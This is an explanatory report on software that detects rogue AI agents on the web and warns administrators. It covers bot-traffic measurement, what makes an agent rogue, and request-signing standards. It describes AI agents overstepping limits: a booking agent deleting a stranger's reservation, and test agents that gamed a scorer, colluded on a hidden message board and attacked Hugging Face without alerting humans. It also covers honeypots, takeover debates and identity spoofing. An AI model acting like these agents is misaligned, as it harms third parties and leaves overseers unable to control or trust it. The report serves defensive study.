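# Software agents that detect rogue AI bots on the internet and warn system administrators

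## The idea of a counter-agent and the traffic it would watch

A counter-agent is software that watches internet traffic or public websites for AI agents acting where they should not, and warns the people who run the affected systems. An AI agent is a program that sends requests to internet services while a language model chooses each step toward a goal. No single product does everything a counter-agent would have to do, but the parts exist separately. Companies sell software that distinguishes automated visitors from human ones, security researchers run decoy servers to catch intruders, and some organisations write to strangers whose machines have security holes.

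The warning goes to an administrator, the person or team that runs a website, server or network and can act on the warning. To find out who has been visiting, administrators usually start with the server log, a file with one line for each request the server receives.

### What a log line shows and hides

A typical line holds the numeric network address that the request came from, the time, the page or file requested, and a name that the visiting software supplies for itself. Some of these names make the bot easy to identify. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists about 790 visits a day in the publication's own logs from "GPTBot", which collects possible training data for OpenAI, and about 11,100 from "ChatGPT-User", which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT.

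A single log line is weak evidence, but a series of them can show a pattern. A person opens a page, reads for a while and clicks on something. AI bots often send many requests at once and may go to pages that hardly anyone visits, according to Wildani and Ahmad in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, an article from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other websites.

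Any program can send any software name to the log, including that of an ordinary browser, so the name "Chrome" doesn't show that a visitor is human. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), an analysis of Cloudflare's public data, found that 78.6% of bot traffic carried Chrome's name, compared with 68.3% of human traffic.

The network address is more reliable, but it rarely identifies a person. Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta, runs in a browser on a rented machine in a data centre. When the bot-detection company DataDome sampled Muse's traffic, 99.3% of the requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, as Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports. If someone asks Muse to book a table, the request therefore reaches the restaurant's server from the kind of address that a scraper would use.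 Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem that servers can observe the intermediary but not the user behind it. The log also has no field for the instruction that prompted the visit.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

A bot is any program that makes requests without a person directing each one. Scripted bots are the simplest kind and follow steps that a programmer fixed beforehand. For example, an uptime checker loads the same page every minute to see whether the site still works, and a fraudster's script tries stolen card numbers on a checkout page. Crawlers follow links and copy pages in bulk, for a search engine or for training a language model. A crawler doesn't need a language model to decide where to go next, even if it carries an AI company's name.

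Older automation had a limited set of permitted actions, so an observer could mostly list in advance what it would do and how it might fail. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue that this is no longer possible when an AI agent working for a user chooses its own tools and intermediate steps as it runs. An agent also takes its orders from individual customers, whereas a crawler follows its owner's, as Lee points out in *The age of agents*, so two visits by the same product on the same afternoon may have quite different purposes. A visit can also pass from a person to an agent midway. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, give the example of a shopper who browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an automated assistant.

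AI attack agents use the same technology to break into systems. Only some of them work for a human attacker. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from an internal security evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Observer, *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web*, 2026).

Every AI agent, whoever directs it, consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a web page on its own. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. A web server interacts only with the harness, so its logs may contain traces of a particular harness, such as its browser or how it retries failed requests, without directly showing which model chose the steps.

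Since the model reads whatever the harness retrieves, the text of a web page can influence what the agent does next. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a language model will read it, to make the model follow it as an instruction. Attackers use it to make an agent act against its own user, and defenders can use it to detect that a visitor is an AI agent. Defenders also use honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, so any contact with one is suspicious.

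### How much of the traffic is automated

Cloudflare is well placed to measure bot traffic because, by its own figure, more than 20% of the web sits behind its network (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). Bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Cloudflare data reported by Observer. Headlines about bots outnumbering people are based on this figure.

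The bot share depends heavily on which requests one counts. TechnologyChecker counted web requests of every kind in the same Cloudflare data and got a bot share of 35.49% for July to September 2026. A likely reason for the gap is that a person's browser also requests a page's images, fonts and scripts, while many bots request only the text. The share also depends on how Cloudflare classifies its visitors. On 24 September it rose by about two percentage points in a day, with similar jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks this was probably due to a change in classification rather than in visitors' behaviour.

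AI agents in the strict sense are a much smaller group. According to Help Net Security, DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI companies' software in the third quarter of 2026, almost half of them from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers, which are agents that operate a web browser on a user's behalf, made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. That is about 0.7% of September's AI traffic, assuming traffic was spread evenly across the quarter. Muse made a third of September's agentic browser requests, although it became fully available only on the 22nd.

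These counts cover only what DataDome could recognise on its own customers' sites. Detection systems register traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern, and agents that imitate human browsing often get past them (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). The true figure for agents is therefore probably higher, by an unknown amount. Rogue agents, which act outside what the site, their user or their developer has allowed, make up an unknown fraction of that figure.

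An administrator who finds a bot in the log still knows little about whether it is an intruder. Blocking every bot would shut out search engines and paying customers' assistants along with the intruders.

### The five jobs

A working counter-agent would have to do five things in order.

1. Observe. It needs a supply of evidence, such as server logs, network traffic, an AI developer's records of its own agents, or public pages on which agents have left posts and edits.
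2. Decide that the visitor is an agent. Some agents give a name that an administrator can verify. For the rest, the counter-agent has to infer it from technical traits and behaviour.
3. Decide that the agent is unwelcome. This is a question about permission, and traffic alone often cannot answer it. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive places such as login, payment and form pages. An attacker would go there too, but so would any assistant doing what its user asked.
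4. Find who can act. Often this is the administrator of the affected system, whom an outsider may have trouble identifying. It may also be the hosting company whose machine the agent runs on, or the AI developer that can switch the agent off.
5. Warn them credibly. An unexpected message claiming that an AI has broken into a company's server looks much like a scam, so the recipient needs some means of checking it.

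If any job fails, the work before it is wasted. If, for illustration, each of the five jobs succeeds 80% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that the right person receives and believes a warning about a given intrusion is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Commercial bot management concentrates on the first three jobs because its customer is the administrator, so it rarely has to work out whom to warn.

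### Where a counter-agent can sit

The obvious place for a counter-agent is the site itself, where software can follow a visitor through the whole session and compare the visitor's behaviour with what the account normally does. However, it cannot see what the same visitor did on other sites, and most sites have little software of this kind. TechnologyChecker found some bot-defence product on about 19% of 29.9 million live business domains, and most of those used reCAPTCHA, the test that asks visitors to show that they are human.

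A network provider such as Cloudflare sees the same software visiting thousands of unrelated sites, so it can find patterns that no single administrator could. It cannot see traffic outside its own network. It also sells tools for blocking and charging bots, which is a reason to treat its account of the problem's size with some care.

The AI developer has the best evidence for the third job. When an agent runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can read the instruction the agent received and the steps the model chose, so it doesn't have to guess the agent's intent from page requests. But the developer can't see agents that run elsewhere, and anyone can run a model with downloadable weights on private hardware.

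Finally, a counter-agent could crawl the public web as a search engine does, looking for traces that agents leave. It could read public pages without anyone's permission and help administrators who have never heard of it. But it would see only what is public, often after the damage is done. It would also have to do the fourth and fifth jobs in full, because everyone it warned would be a stranger.

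### Earlier forms of the idea

Software that guards a network by itself is older than language models. In 2000 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, announced such a program in a press release, *Intelligent agents challenge computer intruders*. Copies of the program ran on several linked computers and continually shared reports of unusual requests. Pooling these reports was meant to expose intruders who tested a machine's ports (the numbered entrances for different services) slowly, even over a year, to escape notice. No central machine controlled the copies, so an intruder could not disable the group by capturing a single machine. The copies could close ports, tighten firewalls and cut a compromised computer off from the rest.

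In March of that year, the program protected five computers through two full working days of attack by a team of four expert hackers, also from Sandia. Steve Goldsmith, the project's lead scientist, said that if every node on the internet had run it, the "I Love You" virus would not have got past the first machine. A two-day test on five computers is weak evidence for that claim. The press release also gives no count of false alarms, which matter a great deal for a program that can disconnect machines. The last two of the five jobs hardly came up. Owners would install the program on their own computers, unlike defensive software that spreads by itself, and it acted directly where a counter-agent would send a warning. It could even probe an attacker's machine to identify the operating system.

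About a decade later, the US Department of Homeland Security proposed something similar for the whole internet in a paper called *Enabling Distributed Security in Cyberspace*. Its co-author Bruce McConnell told Communications of the ACM that attacks arrive at machine speed and keep changing, while defenders still shared threat information and installed patches by hand. The paper used the human immune system as its model, with devices working together in near-real time to stop an attack, limit its spread and recover. McConnell accepted that people might worry about defensive machines getting out of control, and wanted the design to include barriers to contain them. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the change to elevators that no longer need a human operator, though this somewhat understates the risk because attackers will try to trick defensive machines.

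*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) revives the immune system analogy to argue for defensive AI. It calls for models that learn a system's normal activity and flag departures from it, much as banks already do to detect card fraud. This works best where normal activity is fairly stable, as on a power grid. A public website that had hardly any agentic visitors a year ago has no stable baseline for comparison.

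The proposal closest to a counter-agent for rogue AI came from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, Ozyrus (2025) argues that an autonomous agent could already be gathering money and computing power unnoticed, and that testing models before release is not enough to rule this out. Ozyrus proposes a network of honeypots offering things that a runaway agent would want and an ordinary business would not, such as computing power sold with no identity checks. Some traps would be crude and others well hidden. If agents visited only the crude ones, that would suggest they were still unsophisticated, while visits to the hidden ones would mean that the danger had grown. The combined readings would form a public "threat barometer".

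Ozyrus wanted to set the traps while there were still few agents, to establish a baseline. Agentic browsers now make tens of millions of requests a month, so much of that opportunity has probably gone. The barometer also would not do the fourth job, because a rising reading would be a warning to the general public rather than to a specific administrator.

The post acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid the traps, or have better ways of getting what it needs. A low barometer reading could therefore mean either that no such agents exist or that they are too capable to be caught. Ozyrus still thought the network worth building, since less capable rogue agents also do harm and would have to spend effort avoiding traps. Some commenters objected that the discussion itself could end up in the training data of future models and teach them what to look for. The reply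 was that the operators could publish whether anything had touched a trap while keeping the trap's location and workings secret.

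## What makes an agent rogue

Once a counter-agent has recognised a visitor as an AI agent, it has to decide whether the agent is doing something it shouldn't. The answer depends on whom one asks. The site has rules for its visitors, the user has given the agent a task, and the developer has set limits on what its product may do. These often conflict, so an agent can be rogue in four ways:

- It acts without the site's permission when it does something that the site's rules, or a direct notice from the site's owner, forbid.
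- It acts without its user's permission when it does something that the person who set the task didn't ask for and wouldn't have accepted as a means to it.
- It acts without its developer's permission when it breaks the limits that the maker of the model or the harness has set on its use.
- It is uncontrolled when nobody is able to direct it or switch it off.

An agent that breaks every rule about what it is permitted to do can still be under control if it runs on a company's servers, where an engineer can stop it. An agent that is out of control, meaning that nobody can stop it, might do no harm for months.

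### The fitness class

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an AI agent to book him into gym classes. The agent ran Anthropic's model Claude in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the agent soon reported that it had booked places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed.

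Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and that this had worked. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote, according to the ABC report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* by the security expert Schneier (2026). Andrew told it to undo the change, but it couldn't, so the other person would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. Andrew then had the agent write to the gym's software supplier to explain the flaw.

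The agent clearly lacked the site's permission. The gym's website showed members how far ahead they could book, but its software did not enforce the limit or check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. The missing checks did not amount to consent, but they made the breach harder to notice because the server accepted each request as if it were valid.

It is less clear whether the agent had Andrew's permission. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published advice on the case the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) pointed out that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and treated the case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. However, a person can only move up a waiting list if someone above them leaves or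 loses their place, so Andrew's question came fairly close to asking for the removal. But he had asked whether the move was possible, and the agent made an irreversible change to find out.

It is even harder to say whose permission counts as the developer's, because the harness and the model came from different makers and neither was involved in the task. Andrew could have shut the program down at any point, so control was never in doubt.

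The story seems to rest on Andrew's own account. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and one reader of Schneier's blog advised scepticism for that reason. The case is still useful for testing the definitions because nothing in it requires an unusually capable agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators have documented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 far more thoroughly. OpenAI gave two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, access to investigate it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out before each step.

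The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, whose instructions required each one to break into a practice target through one particular software flaw and no other route. An estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way, an unintended defect of the test. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to find out how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The agents did not need the attack even to cheat, because they had worked out the answers within hours,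 but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded that it should continue. A few held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

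No agent alerted anyone at OpenAI or any other human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Separately, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. So the agents could follow a rule stated by a peer, even while they ignored the limits in their original instructions.

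The investigators stress that their reliance on AI agents weakens these findings. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did this reading. The evidence that agents recognised the attack as out of scope comes from searches of 10 to 30 transcripts, supported by direct quotations. The search for attempts to alert humans covered every transcript, though it may have missed some attempts. Even if it missed several, designers of counter-agents can't rely on rogue agents to report one another.

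In this case the agents had no one's permission. Hugging Face had not agreed to an attack, and OpenAI, which was both user and developer, had limited them to the practice targets. But they were not uncontrolled in the strict sense, because OpenAI ran the models and, after the incident, deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents. Oversight failed, and OpenAI's power to stop the agents was of little use while it didn't know what they were doing. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, OpenAI staff had wiped an earlier message board while fixing a server outage, without knowing that it existed.

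### Agents that do as they are told

An agent can also do serious harm while obeying its user completely. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it labelled GTG-1002, that it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code agent to attack around thirty organisations, and AI carried out 80–90% of the work, according to a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. The agent had permission from its users, but not from the targets or Anthropic. A criminal's attack agent would be in the same position.

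The developer's permission means less when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private hardware, where the developer can't monitor it, or divides the work between models from different companies. In an attack on the Mexican government, hackers combined Claude with a model from OpenAI. Each company could have set limits on its own model, but neither could see the whole operation.

The shopping agent is the mildest case and has caused the most legal argument. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things at the customer's request. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to include a name in the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognise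 and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Two courts came to opposite conclusions about whose permission counts. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being. It thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. In its view, the user is the one who accesses Amazon's platform, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

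The appeals court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the question isn't settled for good. But under the ruling, an agent can break a site's stated rules without anyone committing a hacking offence, even though both are often called "unauthorised".

The table shows whether each party had given permission, and whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

| Case | Site | User | Developer | Could anyone stop it? |
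|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking assistant | No | Doubtful | Unclear | Yes, Andrew |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | No | No | Yes, OpenAI |
| GTG-1002's attack agent | No | Yes | No | Yes, the attackers or Anthropic |
| Comet's assistant on Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the customer or Perplexity |

### The dispute over the word

Some experts think "rogue" is the wrong word even for the Hugging Face attack. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, as saying, "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do." Misra called the test environment's security extremely lax and said the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, described the attack as negligence. Guerrero-Saade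 sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the company.

The investigation gives some support to this view. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, although the investigators did not examine whether this explained the attack. The impossible tasks also gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. These factors could explain the attack even if the agents had not developed aims of their own.

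But this argument is about what caused the behaviour, which is a separate question from whether it was permitted. An agent can do what its training rewarded and still break an explicit instruction, as these agents did. Even if OpenAI was negligent, that would not give the agents permission to be at Hugging Face.

People who speak of lost control worry mostly about what could happen next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower AI development, and wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, said this could start with an agent obtaining computing power from a cloud company. If the agent ran there, either paying the bill itself or hidden from whoever was paying, its developer could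 no longer shut it down.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks an AI takeover is unlikely anytime soon. The most capable models need huge data centres, and few places could host them. Thickstun would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself onto other systems.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an agent can leave the machines that its developer runs. A harness can run on an ordinary rented computer, but the developer can cut it off if the model it relies on is on the developer's servers. Thickstun's argument is strong for the largest models and weaker for smaller ones that anyone can download. The Hugging Face attack does little to settle the disagreement, because OpenAI was running the models. It is good evidence that a developer can fail to notice what its agents are doing, which is a different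 and more ordinary way to lose control.

### What a site can observe

In all four cases in the table, the site's administrators had not given permission. Permission is also the only column they could have filled in alone, because they know the site's rules and can see what a visitor does, but can't see who ordered it.

The gym's server received a request to cancel the stranger's booking. The request could have been the same if Andrew had ordered the cancellation, if the agent had improvised it, or if Andrew had found the flaw and used it by hand. Hugging Face's administrators were in a similar position. They could see intruders using stolen credentials, but they would have seen the same thing if a criminal gang or an intelligence agency had attacked.

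The visitor's choice of target may offer a clue. The intruders at Hugging Face were searching for material about cybersecurity tests, an odd target for an ordinary thief, so an alert administrator might have suspected an AI agent trying to cheat on one. But a person could also have had reasons to want those files, and even if the target suggests an agent's purpose, it doesn't show whether someone gave the agent that purpose.

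Even with inside access, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is rogue. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, but still found the agents' main motives often ambiguous. The chain of command was also complicated. One agent had sent hundreds of work assignments to others, some of which passed on parts of the work. The investigators thought that agents might have taken these requests for legitimate instructions. If so, an agent that disobeyed OpenAI could have been following another agent's instructions.

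A counter-agent that watches a site can usually report that an agent is unauthorised, but not that it is uncontrolled. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six basic questions that current detection methods are "poorly equipped to address", including which activity is agentic and which is human-directed, whether an agent is operating within its authorised boundaries, and under whose authority it is acting.

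It is easy to show that an agent is unauthorised when the owner has given notice, as Amazon did, or when the site displays a limit, as the gym did. If a site has never decided what agents may do, a counter-agent has no rule to apply and can only report that the behaviour is unusual. A warning that calls an agent unauthorised should therefore name the rule the agent broke. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, it should not imply that breaking a rule is automatically a crime.

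### Which warnings need to say who is in control

The administrator of an affected site should usually take the same first steps whether an attacking agent is following orders or acting on its own. The gym's supplier had to add the missing check regardless of what Andrew had told his assistant, and Hugging Face had to revoke the stolen credentials regardless of who was using them. Waiting to find out who was in charge would only have given the intruders more time.

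A developer needs to know whether its agent is following a customer's orders, but it can check its own records if the warning has enough detail to find the right session. A user like Andrew already knows what he asked for and may only need to hear what his agent did.

It matters to prosecutors whether a person ordered the action or the agent improvised it. IBTimes UK lists three offences in Australian law that might fit the gym case, and each requires proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew might have known this if he had ordered the cancellation, but if the agent improvised it, perhaps no person knew.

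Governments also need to know whether anyone controls an agent, because an uncontrolled one calls for a different response. If an attacker is directing the agent, the police can look for the attacker. If a developer has failed to notice what the agent is doing, as with the OpenAI agents that used a public wiki as a message board, telling the developer may be enough to stop it. If nobody controls the agent, the authorities would have to find the machines it runs on and persuade or compel their owners to switch it off, possibly in several countries at once. A false report of an uncontrolled agent would do considerable harm, and traffic at a single site would almost never be enough to justify a report. The evidence would have to come from whoever hosts the agent or runs its model.

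## Agents that say who they are

A site's own records rarely show who runs an agent, but that company or person, called the operator, can identify itself with each request. The oldest forms of identification are easy to fake, and the newest relies on cryptography.

### Names and robots.txt

The user-agent name recorded in the server log is the weakest form of identification because any program can fake it. Even honest operators may have trouble with it. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the operator of an agent using the Chromium browser may want to send the browser's usual name so that pages display properly, but also want sites to tell the agent apart from an ordinary browser.

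Attackers now use the names of AI agents as cover, a form of spoofing (presenting a false identity). Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports figures from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. In one October week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, because attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. Cequence counted only about two thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries that week.

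Cequence also looked for bots that used agents' names while searching its customers' sites for configuration files, keys and administrators' control pages. It blocked 37,917 such visits between 16 May and 15 November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The number rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of about 1,450 a day in mid-October. In 63% of all visits made under the names of Perplexity's agents, the bot was looking for secrets. Cequence cautioned that this did not implicate Perplexity, since any bot can use its name.

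These figures come from a vendor's own customers, and Cequence decided which visits were genuine. A single attacker can also dominate them. The marketplace received more than ten times as many false visits in a week as all the probing Cequence counted in six months. The 63% is hard to interpret without the number of visits it is based on. The marketplace case is more convincing because it depends less on Cequence's judgement, since no shopping assistant would request the sign-in page hundreds of thousands of times and fail every time.

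Impersonating an agent has become more useful to attackers as agents have started to do more. In November, 13% of visits by the established agents that Cequence tracked involved signing in, booking, buying or something similar, up from 1.4% in May. Sites used to assume that good bots only read pages, but they now have to let some good bots submit forms. Researchers at Radware, another security company, expect impostors to copy whichever agent has the weakest verification, according to TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*. If so, when an AI company makes its own agent harder to imitate, impostors may switch to imitating a competitor's.

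Site owners use the same names in robots.txt, a text file at a standard place on a website that lists the pages the owner asks bots not to fetch. An owner might ask GPTBot to stay away from the whole site and all other bots to stay out of one folder. The server will still deliver a page to a bot that ignores the file. For a counter-agent, robots.txt is mainly useful as a record of the owner's wishes. If a bot fetches the file and then opens a page that it excludes, the counter-agent can name the exact rule in its warning.

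The traditional robots.txt file covers which pages a bot may fetch, but not what it may do with them. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to agree on a vocabulary for describing permitted uses. In minutes from the IETF (2026), the group's chair says it makes progress at meetings but little between them.

### Checking the address

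A network address is harder to fake than a name, because the server sends its reply to the address given in the request. Some operators publish the address ranges their bots use, so an administrator can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot comes from one of OpenAI's published addresses.

Administrators can also check a visitor's address through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The server first looks up the name attached to the address. Whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, including one ending in google.com, so the server then looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. An impostor fails this second lookup because only the owner of google.com can set which addresses its names lead to.

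Both checks would have exposed a false name at the marketplace if the real agent's operator had supported them. They work less well for agents on rented machines. The cloud company owns the addresses and may later give one to another customer, and little ensures that an operator's published list matches the machines it rents. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and Meunier and Major warn that the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous use. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare also mentioned operational problems with the DNS method at a July 2025 meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

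### How a signed request works

A signed request carries its own proof of identity, so it doesn't matter which address it comes from. The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, set out in a draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google. The operator signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, which cannot make new ones.

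Suppose that a company runs an assistant from the domain assistant.example, and the assistant wants a page from restaurant.example.

1. The company publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on assistant.example. The site's ordinary web encryption lets a visitor confirm that the file came from that domain.
2. Before sending the request, the assistant's harness assembles a short text to sign. This must contain the restaurant's domain (or the full address of the page), the place where the company publishes its keys, the time of signing, an expiry time, a code that identifies the key, and a label for Web Bot Auth.
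3. The harness signs the text with the private key. It adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. One gives the location of the keys, another lists what the signature covers, and the third holds the signature.
4. The restaurant's server, or a network provider in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits.
5. The server assembles the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against the key. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part or if the signature has expired.

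The result can be "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the server could not get enough information to decide, perhaps because assistant.example was offline. Meunier and Major advise against counting this as either a pass or a failure.

At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could put someone else's public key on their own website. The current draft addresses this by making the signature cover the location of the keys. An impostor who copies the assistant's public key still can't sign anything with it, and the assistant's real signatures point to assistant.example. The server also has to look up the key and its location together, so that it doesn't attribute one operator's request to another.

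Someone who copies a signed request could also resend it, which is called a replay attack. Encryption hides the headers on their way to the site, but a careless intermediary or a leaked log might expose them. A signature for restaurant.example is useless at any other site, but if it covers only the domain, a thief can attach it to any request to that site, including a login attempt, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum lifetime of 24 hours, which still gives an automated attacker a lot of time.

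Operators can limit the damage by signing more of the request. If the signature also covers the page and the type of request, a thief can only repeat the same action on the same page. To protect the contents of a form, the harness must also add and sign a digest, a short code computed from those contents. The strongest protection is a nonce, a number that the site accepts only once. This requires all the site's servers to share a record of used numbers and check it before accepting a request. The draft leaves these protections optional, so with the minimum signature, a "verified" result shows that the operator recently signed a request to this site, but not necessarily this one.

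Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything with it. The operator can remove the key from its published file, but a site will keep accepting the key until its saved copy expires, and the protocol has no way to alert the site sooner.

### The standard in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF formed a working group for it in October 2025, with a charter that called for the group to submit technical specifications for approval by April 2026 (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025). Less than two weeks after the group formed, several participants at its meeting in Montréal asked what problem it was meant to solve. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss this, and one chair, David Schinazi, concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter (IETF minutes, 2025).

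The group was still discussing possible uses in April 2026, when it should have finished. In July it gave equal time to signed requests and a rival proposal for anonymous authentication, according to an IETF agenda (2026). The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a working document on 1 September. Adoption gives the draft some standing, but the group can still change it substantially or abandon it.

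Developers have implemented the draft without waiting for its approval. Meunier and Major list eleven public implementations for software that sends requests and three for servers that check them. Cloudflare hosts the code for six of the fourteen. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, has published one for AI agents, and there is a module for the widely used Apache web server. All fourteen are listed under earlier versions of the draft, so some may not match the current one. The list shows that the method works in ordinary web software, but not how many agents sign their requests or how many sites check the signatures. Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature.

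### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves only that someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the request. A criminal could register a new domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures. If the domain got a bad reputation, the criminal could move to another. Meunier and Major accept this, and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests."

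A request signed by a well-known operator can still be harmful. If OpenAI had signed all the traffic leaving its test environment in July, the attack on Hugging Face would have carried valid signatures, but Hugging Face would have known at once which company to call. Signatures therefore help a counter-agent find someone who can act more than they help it decide whether an agent is unwelcome. They only help if agents can't get around the software that signs their requests, which is doubtful for agents that have already escaped from a test.

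Signatures are most useful against the kind of spoofing that Cequence reported, because an attacker can't sign as Perplexity without Perplexity's key. But a site can only assume that an unsigned visitor using Perplexity's name is fake if it knows that Perplexity signs all its requests. Some operators would also rather not be recognisable. Perplexity declined to give its shopping assistant a name that Amazon could have used to block it, and a signature would have made blocking just as easy.

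Experts disagree about what to conclude from a missing signature. Meunier and Major say it reveals nothing about the sender, not even whether the sender is automated. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that a missing or broken identifier can be a good reason to examine a visitor more closely.

The value of a missing signature as evidence depends on how many harmless agents sign. Suppose a site receives 10,000 agent visits, of which 100 are hostile and unsigned. If 5% of the 9,900 harmless visits are signed, 9,405 are not, and about 1% of unsigned visits are hostile. That is nearly the same share as among all visits, so a missing signature is almost useless as evidence. If 95% of harmless visits are signed, only 495 are not, and the hostile share of unsigned visits rises to about 17%. That would justify a closer look, but blocking all unsigned agents would still turn away about five harmless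 visits for every hostile one. The calculation also assumes that the site already knows which visitors are agents. A missing signature can't establish that, because people don't sign their requests, and neither do agents that pose as people using ordinary browsers.

### Identifiers for individual agents

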